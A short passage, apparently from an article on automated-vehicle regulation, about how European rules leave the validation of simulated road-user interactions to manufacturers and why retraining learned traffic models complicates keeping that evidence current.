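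The European rules mention interaction between road users among the things a manufacturer should validate. But they set no limit on how far simulated reactions may differ from real ones, and they prescribe no test for road users controlled by a learned model. The manufacturer proposes the measures and thresholds, and the approval authority decides whether they are good enough.

Learned traffic models also make it harder to keep such evidence up to date. If engineers change the braking parameter in IDM, they can work out from the formula which reactions will change. Retraining a transformer can change its reactions in any situation, including ones the new data didn't cover. A manufacturer that retrains its traffic model every month would have to repeat the validation each time, or at least rerun a fixed set of tests with outside driving software to check whether the reactions had changed.
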